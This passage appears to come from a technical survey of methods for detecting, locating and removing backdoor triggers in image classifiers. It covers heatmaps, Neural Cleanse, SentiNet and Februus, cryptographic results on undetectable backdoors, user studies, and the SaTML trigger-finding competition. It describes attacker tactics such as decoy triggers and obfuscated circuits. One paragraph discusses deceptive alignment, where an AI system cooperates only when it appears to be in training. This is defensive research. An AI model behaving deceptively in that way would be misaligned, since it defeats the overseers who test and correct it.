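Yang and colleagues compared the methods, using the best settings for each family, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and traffic signs. The visible trigger was a half-transparent watermark. Methods based on pixel gradients or on integration along a path generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. SmoothGrad was among the best at finding the important pixels, and the integration methods were the most stable across datasets. Guided Grad-CAM did far better than Grad-CAM, as it had in Lin and colleagues' overlap figures.

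The ranking leaves out LIME and occlusion, which Yang and colleagues exclude as unreliable and computationally demanding. These methods did best on restoration in Lin and colleagues' tests and on correlation in Casper and colleagues' tests, so we can't tell from BackX whether its top-ranked methods would beat them. The concern about computation is justified, though, since feature ablation took more than 75 seconds for a single image on VGG-16 in Lin and colleagues' tests.

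How visible a trigger is to a person seems to be a poor guide to whether a heatmap will highlight it. Yang and colleagues saw no improvement in the heatmaps when they made the watermark more visible. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network barely has to adjust its weights to respond to it. Zhou and colleagues had also varied the visibility of their planted features, for example by changing the font size of a watermark, and found a consistent benefit only for SHAP on watermarks.

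Yang and colleagues also tested invisible triggers that differ from one image to the next. On the small photographs and traffic signs, the pixel-level methods did very well, and even Grad-CAM was competitive. But these triggers may be fragile, in which case a method could do well in a restoration test without locating them accurately. The researchers excluded ImageNet from this part because restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the backdoor there.

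### Triggers that depend on each other

Integrated gradients can miss a trigger that matches the baseline or one whose effect levels off early on the path from the baseline to the image. A third difficulty, raised in *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), is that a trigger's effect may depend on other parts of the image. Integrated gradients give each pixel its own score, so the map doesn't show which pixels matter only in combination.

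One test of whether heatmaps highlight the trigger used decoy patches. In one model, one patch was the real trigger and another was a decoy that left the correct label in place. The trigger alone caused the attacker's label in 98.35% of images, and the decoy alone in 0.02%. When both were present, integrated gradients and three of its variants gave the decoy too much importance. In another model, two patches together caused the attacker's label in 98.94% of images, but separately in only 2.42% and 3.39%. The existing methods still highlighted a single patch that changed nothing.

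An attacker could use this to mislead an auditor by training the network to detect a harmless bright star and stamping it beside the real trigger, so that the heatmap highlights both. Occlusion should work better against such a decoy, because covering the star doesn't change the label. It would have trouble with two triggers that each work alone, because covering one leaves the other in place, so the map might mark neither.

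Kumari and colleagues propose a method, Xplain, which adds noise and a second copy of the baseline along the route. They report that it found both triggers and was not misled by a lone patch, but they judged the trigger maps largely by eye. Ordinary integrated gradients also found the trigger in the simplest case, where there was only one. With a black baseline, Xplain's formula makes the route end at a noisy image about twice as bright as the original, so the scores no longer have to add up to the change in output for the photograph the auditor wants explained.

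### Turning a heatmap into an alarm or a repair

A heatmap can be useful in a defence even if it is too rough to satisfy an auditor. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region, then tests that region's effect on other images. MISA, a later method from Kiourti and colleagues, also tests suspicious regions this way.

SentiNet first draws a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every pixel with at least 15% of the maximum brightness. That area often includes ordinary objects as well as the trigger, so it also draws maps for other classes that parts of the photograph suggest, and removes from the first map any area it shares with them. On the stamped harvester, the map for "tench" might cover both the yellow square and a wheel, and subtracting the map for "harvester" would leave the square.

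SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto clean images. A large region could change their labels just by covering the objects, so the system repeats the test with the region filled with a meaningless pattern, such as random noise. If the yellow square makes the network label 98 of 100 photographs "tench", but a square of noise leaves it confident in its predictions, the yellow square's colour and pattern must be responsible. A classifier fitted to clean examples then determines from the number of changed labels and the average confidence whether to raise an alarm.

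SentiNet caught 96.22% of malicious images and passed 95.36% of clean ones, averaged over three kinds of attack, two of which tampered with the network. At those rates, if one image in a thousand carried a trigger, SentiNet would raise almost 50 false alarms for each malicious image it caught.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs images instead of rejecting them. A self-driving car, for example, can't discard its view of a stop sign just because it looks suspicious. Februus cuts out the image region where the Grad-CAM map is brightest, fills the hole with a neutral colour, and uses a separate network to paint in what was probably there. The repainting is necessary because cutting alone lowered the classifier's performance by as much as 10%. Februus treats every image this way, so it doesn't need to detect whether a trigger is present.

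The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to nearly zero across ten backdoored networks, with triggers that included a facial tattoo and a flag on a T-shirt. It also worked for triggers covering up to a quarter of the image.

Lin and colleagues doubt that heatmaps are accurate enough for either system. In one example on AlexNet, the highlighted region matched a small trigger almost perfectly, yet the few pixels left over still produced the attacker's label after restoration.

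The objection applies more to Februus, which has to remove enough of the trigger to disable it, than to SentiNet, which only has to capture a piece that works when pasted onto other images. If a few pixels left behind by Februus can activate a backdoor, a partly captured trigger may also activate it in SentiNet's test, which would help SentiNet detect the attack.

The choice of network probably explains some of the disagreement about repair. Lin and colleagues found that restoring the Grad-CAM region corrected an average of 89% of images on ResNet-50, 56% on VGG-16 and 46% on AlexNet. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, compared with 14 by 14 for VGG-16, so its highlighted regions tend to be larger and more likely to contain the whole trigger. Februus has an adjustable threshold, and a user with a VGG-16 could lower it to cut out a wider area, but this would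 also repaint more of the real scene. Lowering the threshold would not help against a faint pattern spread over the whole photograph. Doan and colleagues designed Februus for triggers that someone can place in a scene, such as a sticker or a tattoo.

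## Why is detecting an abnormal model different from detecting an abnormal input?

In the corrected audit, the explanations that best detected backdoored models were poor at flagging trigger images. Caricatures detected every backdoored model, but at most layers they barely separated trigger images from clean ones. Integrated gradients did nearly the reverse. Caricatures of different layers, which Denain and Steinhardt also scored separately, showed the same split.

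| Explanation | Backdoored models detected | AUROC on trigger images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Caricatures, a middle layer | 5 of 6 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Caricatures, the last layer tested | 0 of 6 | 0.69–0.93 |

The split remains with another distance measure, the VGG version of LPIPS. The middle layer detects all six models but stays close to chance on trigger images, while the last layer detects only one model but reaches AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on trigger images. Some layers do a little of both. For example, one late layer detects five of the six models and also flags the triggers of several of them fairly well.

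### What each test compares

Both tests use the anomaly score. Ignoring noise, we can write it for a photograph x as

score(x) = 1 + s + r · t(x)

where t(x) is 1 if the photograph contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number s is the side effect of the poisoned training on how the model processes every photograph, and r is the model's extra response to the trigger.

Success at detecting abnormal models does not predict success at detecting abnormal inputs, or vice versa. Model detection uses only clean photographs, where t(x) is 0 and the average score is 1 + s, so it depends only on s. Input flagging compares the suspect model's scores on stamped and clean photographs, so s cancels out and only r matters. A model with s = 0.4 and r = 0 stands out from the references, but its input-flagging AUROC is 0.5. With s = 0 and r = 1, the AUROC is 1 even though the model looks normal on clean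 photographs.

This may explain the difference between the layers. Activations just before the output mostly reflect the predicted label. That label is usually normal on a clean photograph and wrong on a stamped one, so s is small and r is large just before the output. In the middle of the network, the square has little effect, but the poisoned training may have changed features that respond to every photograph.

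The side effect also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. In half of the audit's backdoored models, 30% to 50% of the training images carried the trigger, and Denain and Steinhardt expected this to make those models fairly easy to detect. Poisoning 1% of the images would probably leave a smaller side effect, and caricatures might not reveal that the model is abnormal. The response to the trigger is harder to reduce, because a backdoor is useless if it doesn't change the output. The audit's success at detecting abnormal models may therefore carry over to other attacks less well than its success at flagging inputs.

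### Searching for a trigger with Neural Cleanse

A test for abnormal models can avoid relying on side effects if the auditor finds a way to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse (2019) attempts this with clean images and no reference models. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes three steps. The first is to pick a class and search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images from all other classes to it. Using the mask M and pattern Δ from the stamping formula, the search minimises

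Σ over clean images x of loss(f((1 − M)x + MΔ), class) + λ · Σ |M|

where the loss is small when the network f predicts the chosen class, and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. The second step repeats the search for every class. The third checks whether the patch for one class is much smaller than the others. A normal network should need a large alteration before it labels every photograph "tench", whereas a backdoored one has a shortcut.

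Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to identify patches that are much smaller than the rest. Suppose the patches for seven classes cover 20, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 125 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 14.8. The 20-pixel patch is 80 / 14.8 = 5.4 of these units below the median, while the 125-pixel patch is only 1.7 above it. The auditor would conclude that the model has a backdoor and that its target is the class with the 20-pixel patch.

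The method assumes that the trigger works on images of any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. If a yellow square turns only harvesters into tench, there may be no small patch that works on every class. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of classes, so ImageNet requires 1,000 searches.

Some normal classes also have small patches that make a network predict that class when added to other images. In one example in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search on a CIFAR-10 network produced a pattern that looked like an airplane, and adding it to other images made the network predict "airplane". A pattern like this can work without any poisoning, so the search can wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored. The search can also get stuck and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

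Even when Neural Cleanse correctly identifies a backdoored model, the auditor may not be able to recognise the images that contain the trigger. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the recovered pattern can differ from the real trigger, and the method becomes less effective as triggers get larger. If the real trigger is a yellow square but the search finds a scatter of yellow dots that also activates the backdoor, an auditor who scans incoming photographs for the dots could miss every photograph with the square.

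### Exciting suspicious neurons

In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) also start from clean images, but they explain a class the network did not predict. For a clean photograph of a harvester, they would measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to "tench". They average these contributions over the clean images and rank the neurons. Then they excite the neurons in that order, using twice the highest activation in the layer, and record how the network's accuracy changes.

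The accuracy should collapse after the first few neurons in a backdoored network, because they activate the backdoor, and fall more gradually in a normal one. The researchers repeat this for every class and give the accuracy curves to a second network they trained to tell backdoored models from normal ones.

Tests of the method covered four collections of 810 to 1,104 models each. The AUROC here measures how well the method distinguishes backdoored models from normal ones, rather than abnormal images from normal ones.

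| Collection of models | Sikka and colleagues | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Traffic signs with patch triggers | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Traffic signs with patch or photo-filter triggers | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| The same kinds of trigger, with adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.61 |

These figures come from a version that uses integrated gradients, the method that detected only one backdoored model in the audit. In the audit, the heatmaps explained the predicted class on clean photographs, and a dormant backdoor contributes little to that prediction. Sikka and colleagues apply the method to every possible target class and then activate the suspicious neurons. They also have far more information than Denain and Steinhardt's auditor, because they train the final detector on 80% of the models in each collection, labeled by whether they have backdoors.

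The ranking depends on neurons that respond both to the trigger and to ordinary features of the target class. A neuron with a weight of 5 for "tench" and an activation of 0.1 on a clean photograph contributes 0.5 to that class, but with an activation of zero it would contribute nothing, however large its weight. If a backdoor relied entirely on neurons that are inactive without the trigger, like those in *BadNets*, this method might not find those neurons.

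The results also depend on the attack. The AUROC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on images from every class, but 0.55 when it worked on images from only one. It was 0.78 when at least 29% of the training data was poisoned and 0.62 when less was poisoned. This supports the suspicion that heavy poisoning makes a model easier to detect from clean images, although the method also tries to activate the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does.

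### False alarms when triggers are rare

An auditor checks a model once, but an input detector has to check every input that arrives. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of clean inputs. Among a million inputs, 100 contain a trigger, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags about 50,000 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

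The audit could not measure a rate that low because it used only 40 clean images per model. Even if a threshold flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

Checking the models first can reduce false alarms. Suppose the million inputs are divided equally among 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and one in 100 inputs to those ten contains the trigger, which again makes 100 trigger inputs in total. A model detector with the same error rates would flag nine of the backdoored models and about 50 normal ones. If the input detector then checks only the inputs to these 59 or so models, it raises 81 true alarms and about 2,900 false ones. About one alarm in 37 is real, but this approach misses nine more triggers than checking every input.

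This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. An auditor could also reject the flagged models or investigate each one, which would be impractical for 50,000 images.

### A game with a model and an input

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable even by someone who can inspect the whole model, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task, in which the defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They define the task as a game about functions that label every input 0 or 1:

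1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must label x* differently from f, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more inputs labelled by it, and must say which case it is.

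Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some strategy wins almost always, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it, because otherwise the two cases could look identical. Suppose every function in the class gives the label 1 to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that gives 1 to x* and an f* that gives 1 to some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that gives 1 to one random input, and an unrelated input labelled 0.

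The main theorems cover different classes of functions:

| Class of functions | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | Defender has unlimited computing power | Defence is possible if ε is small enough for the class |
| Any efficiently learnable class | None | Defence is possible in polynomial time |
| A constructed class of random functions | All programs can consult a shared random function | Defence is efficient although learning is not |
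| Circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Efficient defence is impossible |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | All inputs are equally likely | Defence takes about as long as evaluating one tree |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, which is the usual definition of efficient. The efficient defences also require ε to be small enough.

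### Building a reference from the suspect

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If they can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the attacker can restrict the distribution to those inputs and change one label, and the result looks as normal as the original.

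The winning strategy uses the suspect function to build a reference. Suppose ε is one in ten million. The defender draws about two million random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. The chance that any of these labels differs from the original function's is at most 20%. The defender uses this sample to predict the label of the input being tested, then repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's label for that input, the input is probably the trigger.

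With enough votes, this strategy fails with a probability of at most about 15 · d · ε. This bound is 0.15% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million. If a large network had a VC dimension of 25 million, ε would have to be less than about 3 in 100 billion to keep the bound below 1%. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the backdoor affects extremely few ordinary inputs.

The general version takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace its slow step, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

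Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a circuit's special treatment of x* so well that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with both the trigger and the full model. The attacker does this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. If the defender also had the secret key used to build the circuit, however, finding the trigger would be easy.

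### Inspecting how the answer arises

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. The defence for decision trees runs the tree once and rejects the input if the leaf is unusually deep. It doesn't learn anything or draw any samples.

Suppose f has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 1/2³⁰, so the chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. If x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees give different labels to every input that gives the same answers as x* to those a + b questions. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs, so if ε is 1/2⁶⁰, a + b must be at least 60. Since a is almost certainly less than 30, b is almost certainly more than 30, and this unusual depth reveals the trigger.

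Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its answer. Explanation methods are meant to do something similar for neural networks, but simple checks can fail even for logical formulas. One such check looks for a gate, a single logical step, that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every possible combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so the trigger produces no unusual combination at any single gate. The researchers suggest rewriting the formula before checking it.

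The trigger in the game is a random draw from the ordinary inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses the yellow square and stamps it onto photographs that would otherwise almost never contain one. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that the square can be found.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar gap in deceptive alignment, the application that motivated their work. A deceptively aligned AI system cooperates only when it appears to be in training, and nothing ensures that the situations in which it stops cooperating are random. The researchers consider mechanistic defences more promising here than defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

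### Removing or reconstructing a backdoor

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting either the abnormal model or the abnormal input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. It starts with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To calculate 3 + 4 modulo 10, the user picks a random number, say 8, and uses the program to calculate 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. Adding those two results with the program gives 7. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer corrects the errors, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 wrong when asked directly.

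The researchers prove that related methods work for machine-learning models when the true labels are close to certain functions, including linear functions and polynomials. In their setting the attacker may choose the input, which Christiano and colleagues' game does not allow. But the labels of photographs are not known to be close to any such function, so the result does not provide a ready defence for the tench classifier.

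*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn its rule for recognising triggers. If training on 10,000 labelled examples installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a copy. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way.

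Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the models learned it with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using a secret key, both accuracies were about 0.5, which is chance.

This does not contradict the theorem about circuits, in which the attacker writes the function directly. It also does not solve model detection, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor with only clean images has none. In another of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method found usable examples when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but usually failed when the trigger required ten.

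### Do the lattice results of November 2026 matter?

Some of the undetectable backdoors rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems.

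The assessment doesn't discuss backdoors, but the lattice-based construction in the 2022 paper relies on general lattice problems without this special structure, so the new algorithm does not appear to affect it. Another construction relies on digital signatures. It would be more exposed if those signatures depended on module lattices, but it could use a different signature scheme. The theorem about circuits requires only that some one-way function and some method of obfuscation exist, and an attack on one family of lattices doesn't rule out either.

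The attack is also far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that it gains its advantage only for lattices with an extremely large degree, a measure of the size of their structured parts, while standard systems use degrees of 256 to 1,024. For a fixed number of these parts, it runs in about n^O(log n) time, where n is the degree. This grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so even for module lattices, the attack is not polynomial-time and does not directly contradict the usual hardness assumption.

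## Can people use explanations to find a flaw they do not suspect?

Someone who receives the tench classifier has no stamped photographs and no reason to suspect a square. To find the backdoor, they would have to notice something odd in an explanation, guess which feature caused it, and confirm the guess by adding that feature to other photographs. Denain and Steinhardt used a distance measure instead of a person, and Lin and colleagues supplied the stamped photographs, so neither study tested whether people can find a backdoor this way.

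### Rating faulty models from heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's predicted label and a heatmap for each photograph. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

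One of the five models was normal. Another had random weights in its last layer, a third was trained on randomly assigned labels, and a fourth was tested on breeds that were missing from its training data. The fifth relied on a spurious cue, because all the training photographs of each breed had the same background. Beagles stood in a canyon, for example, and Great Pyrenees on snow.

Participants firmly rejected the three faulty models that had no spurious cue, but mostly because of the labels those models predicted. People can see that a beagle has been labeled a pug without looking at a heatmap. The background model was harder to catch because the test photographs also had the familiar backgrounds, so its labels would have looked right. The table gives the average ratings.

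| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, people rated the flawed model slightly higher than the normal one. With the other two heatmaps, they rated it more than 1.5 points lower. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. That seems too harsh for SmoothGrad, although some participants would still have sold the model. For all three methods, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many had therefore noticed the problem but were not sure it mattered.

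The researchers caution that people may have relied on labels because they could recognise the dogs. A tester who cannot tell a healthy knee from an arthritic one on an X-ray could not rely on labels in this way. The task was also easier than searching for a backdoor in one respect, because the photographs on the screen contained the cue.

### Warning people about the cue

In a second study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what difference a warning makes. They used three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a model really relied on a cue, they calculated

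spurious score = P(the model predicts the cue's class with the cue | it predicted another class without it)

and counted a model as flawed if the score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is essentially how researchers measure the success of a backdoor attack, so a tag that passes this test works much like a trigger.

The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with one of three kinds of explanation or with the predictions alone. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps; TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images; and influence functions, which rank the training images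 by their effect on a given prediction. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned rated the flawed model 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. The explanations made them warier, but a 3 means they were undecided. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so their effect on the flawed model's rating may reflect general unease. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the flawed model above the normal one, which suggests a one-point difference in this table is weak evidence.

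Only participants who were both warned and given TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV helped them check a suspicion rather than discover an unsuspected flaw, because users must choose a concept before TCAV can test it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for other concepts did not reveal the problem. They also examined ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so that users don't have to name the cue. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

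### False alarms from a visible tag

The same study also compared the heatmaps without human judges. For a model that relied on the tag, an ideal heatmap would show the tag bright and everything else dark. The researchers measured how closely real heatmaps matched this ideal using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested models that relied on the tag and normal models that ignored it, always using images that contained the tag.

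| Task and heatmap | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age group from hand X-rays, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Age group from hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Age group from hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

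On the dog photographs, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag, because the heatmaps highlight it whether or not the model uses it. The plain gradient's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use it. This is probably because a printed tag has sharp edges, and several heatmap methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, but an auditor would have to compare the suspect model's heatmaps with a normal model's to see it.

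The blurred background caused the opposite problem. Even for models that relied on the blur, the heatmaps' match with the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35, so a person looking at them would have little chance of spotting the blur.

An auditor who does not suspect a cue will probably have only images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps of flawed and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. As a rule of thumb, the researchers count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of these maps looked quite different. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue.

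We also need to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are to each other. If their similarity is also about 0.37, the flawed model does not stand out, but if it is 0.6, it does. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score makes this comparison, and with it integrated gradients detected all four of their spurious-cue models from ordinary photographs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without such cues, and also argues that some explanations may reveal unknown ones. These results are compatible with the poor ratings in the user study, since the participants had no normal heatmaps to compare with. Even if they had detected a difference, they would not have learned from it that the cue was a hospital tag.

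### Synthesising candidate triggers

An auditor without a trigger image can try to make one. In the 2023 study that also compared heatmaps with an edge detector, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 and tested methods that synthesise images to make a network predict a chosen class. Four triggers were patches, and four were styles, such as the texture of jaguar fur or wood grain applied to a whole photograph. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, the researchers relabelled some photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada".

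The patch and style triggers changed the label in 82% to 100% of cases, and the object triggers in 31% to 43%. Planting all of the triggers lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test might have shown that something was wrong, but not what the triggers were.

One of the seven existing methods, the adversarial patch, starts with random pixels and searches for the patch p that maximises

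average over x and T of log P(target class | x with T(p) pasted in) − λ · roughness(p)

where x is a photograph, T moves and distorts the patch at random, and roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The random changes force the patch to work in many photographs, and the penalty discourages patterns that look like static. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse, searches in a similar way with extra penalties on the size and form of the trigger. Four methods were versions of feature visualisation, applied to single neurons in the output layer or deeper inside the network. The seventh method adjusts the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so its patches look more like real objects.

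Casper and colleagues added two methods. One retrains the whole generator so that it produces many different patches instead of one. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that resemble the synthetic patches. It runs about 265,000 natural images through the suspect network and selects the 300 whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It then pastes each into other photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the target class's probability. It also discards images that the network already associates with the target class. When the researchers included the four actual patch triggers among the candidates, SNAFUE ranked only two of them in its top ten.

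The researchers surveyed 1,000 participants to see whether people could use the results. A separate group of 100 saw the results of each of the nine methods, and another 100 saw the results of all nine. For every trigger, participants looked at ten images per method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

The best method reached 49%. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger had guessed at random, the share q who did recognise it would satisfy

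0.49 = q + (1 − q)/8

which gives q = 0.42. This is only approximate, because wrong guesses are not always random. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise produced by TABOR sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

The most successful methods were SNAFUE, the two methods based on image generators, and one version of feature visualisation applied to the output neuron. TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation did not convincingly succeed. No method helped people identify the style triggers. People scored highest when they saw the results of all nine methods, but the margin was not statistically significant.

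A real auditor would have a harder job than these participants, who had a list containing the right answer. The methods also started from the target class of each backdoor and, if the trigger worked only on photographs of one class, from that class too. An auditor who does not know the target would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and look through 10,000 pictures, most of them for classes without a backdoor. The study measures how well people recognise a trigger once the search is limited to the right class.

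### The competition

The researchers then invited others to beat their record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a $4,000 prize for the method that best helped 100 new participants identify the same 12 triggers. It also lists $1,000 for each of four secret triggers, to be split among those who found that trigger. The competition closed in March 2024.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Competitors knew the triggers were natural objects, but had no list of options and only one guess for each, which is closer to a real search. The last column below is based on the descriptions of the entries in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

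| Entry | Place in the survey | Secret triggers found | Compares the suspect with a normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, a new record | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 | No |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 | No |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Not ranked | 1 of 4 | No |

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the suspect network with a normal one. Five entries are too few to show that this made the difference, but it may have, because a class's natural features can hide the trigger. For example, the features of a real bullfrog are usually the strongest evidence for the label "bullfrog", even in a network where a smiley emoji also triggers that label. Tagade and Rumbelow observed that natural features tended to hide the trigger in their own method. A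 normal network responds to the same natural features, so subtracting its response should leave the trigger more exposed.

TextCAVs does this with words. It learns a linear map from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space, to the suspect network's activations. This turns any word into a direction v, and the network's sensitivity to the word is

sensitivity = ⟨v, gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations⟩

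Suppose that for "lawn mower", the suspect network has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "grass" and 0.6 to "spoon", while a normal network has 0.9 and 0.1. "Grass" ranks first by raw sensitivity, but "spoon" ranks first by the difference between the networks, which is 0.5 for "spoon" and 0 for "grass". In the competition, Nicolson used a language model to write the initial list of words and showed participants the five words with the largest differences for each class. The method needs no trigger images, but it can suggest a trigger only if the right word is on the list.

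FEUD turns a rough synthetic patch into a more recognisable picture. It first searches for a patch that produces the target class, penalising patches that look like that class. CLIP then describes the patch, and a diffusion model uses the description to redraw it to look more like a natural image. The captions in Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) show that this can help or mislead. The caption for the fork trigger mentions a fork on a plate, while the one for the apple describes a "blue and green object". A wrong description may lead the diffusion model to turn an ambiguous patch into a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Tagade and Rumbelow deliberately made fewer assumptions about what images look like, which makes their pictures harder to recognise but less likely to contain invented objects.

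The competition showed that people can identify patches and natural objects with suitable help. The style triggers remained elusive.

### A map for a class instead of a photograph

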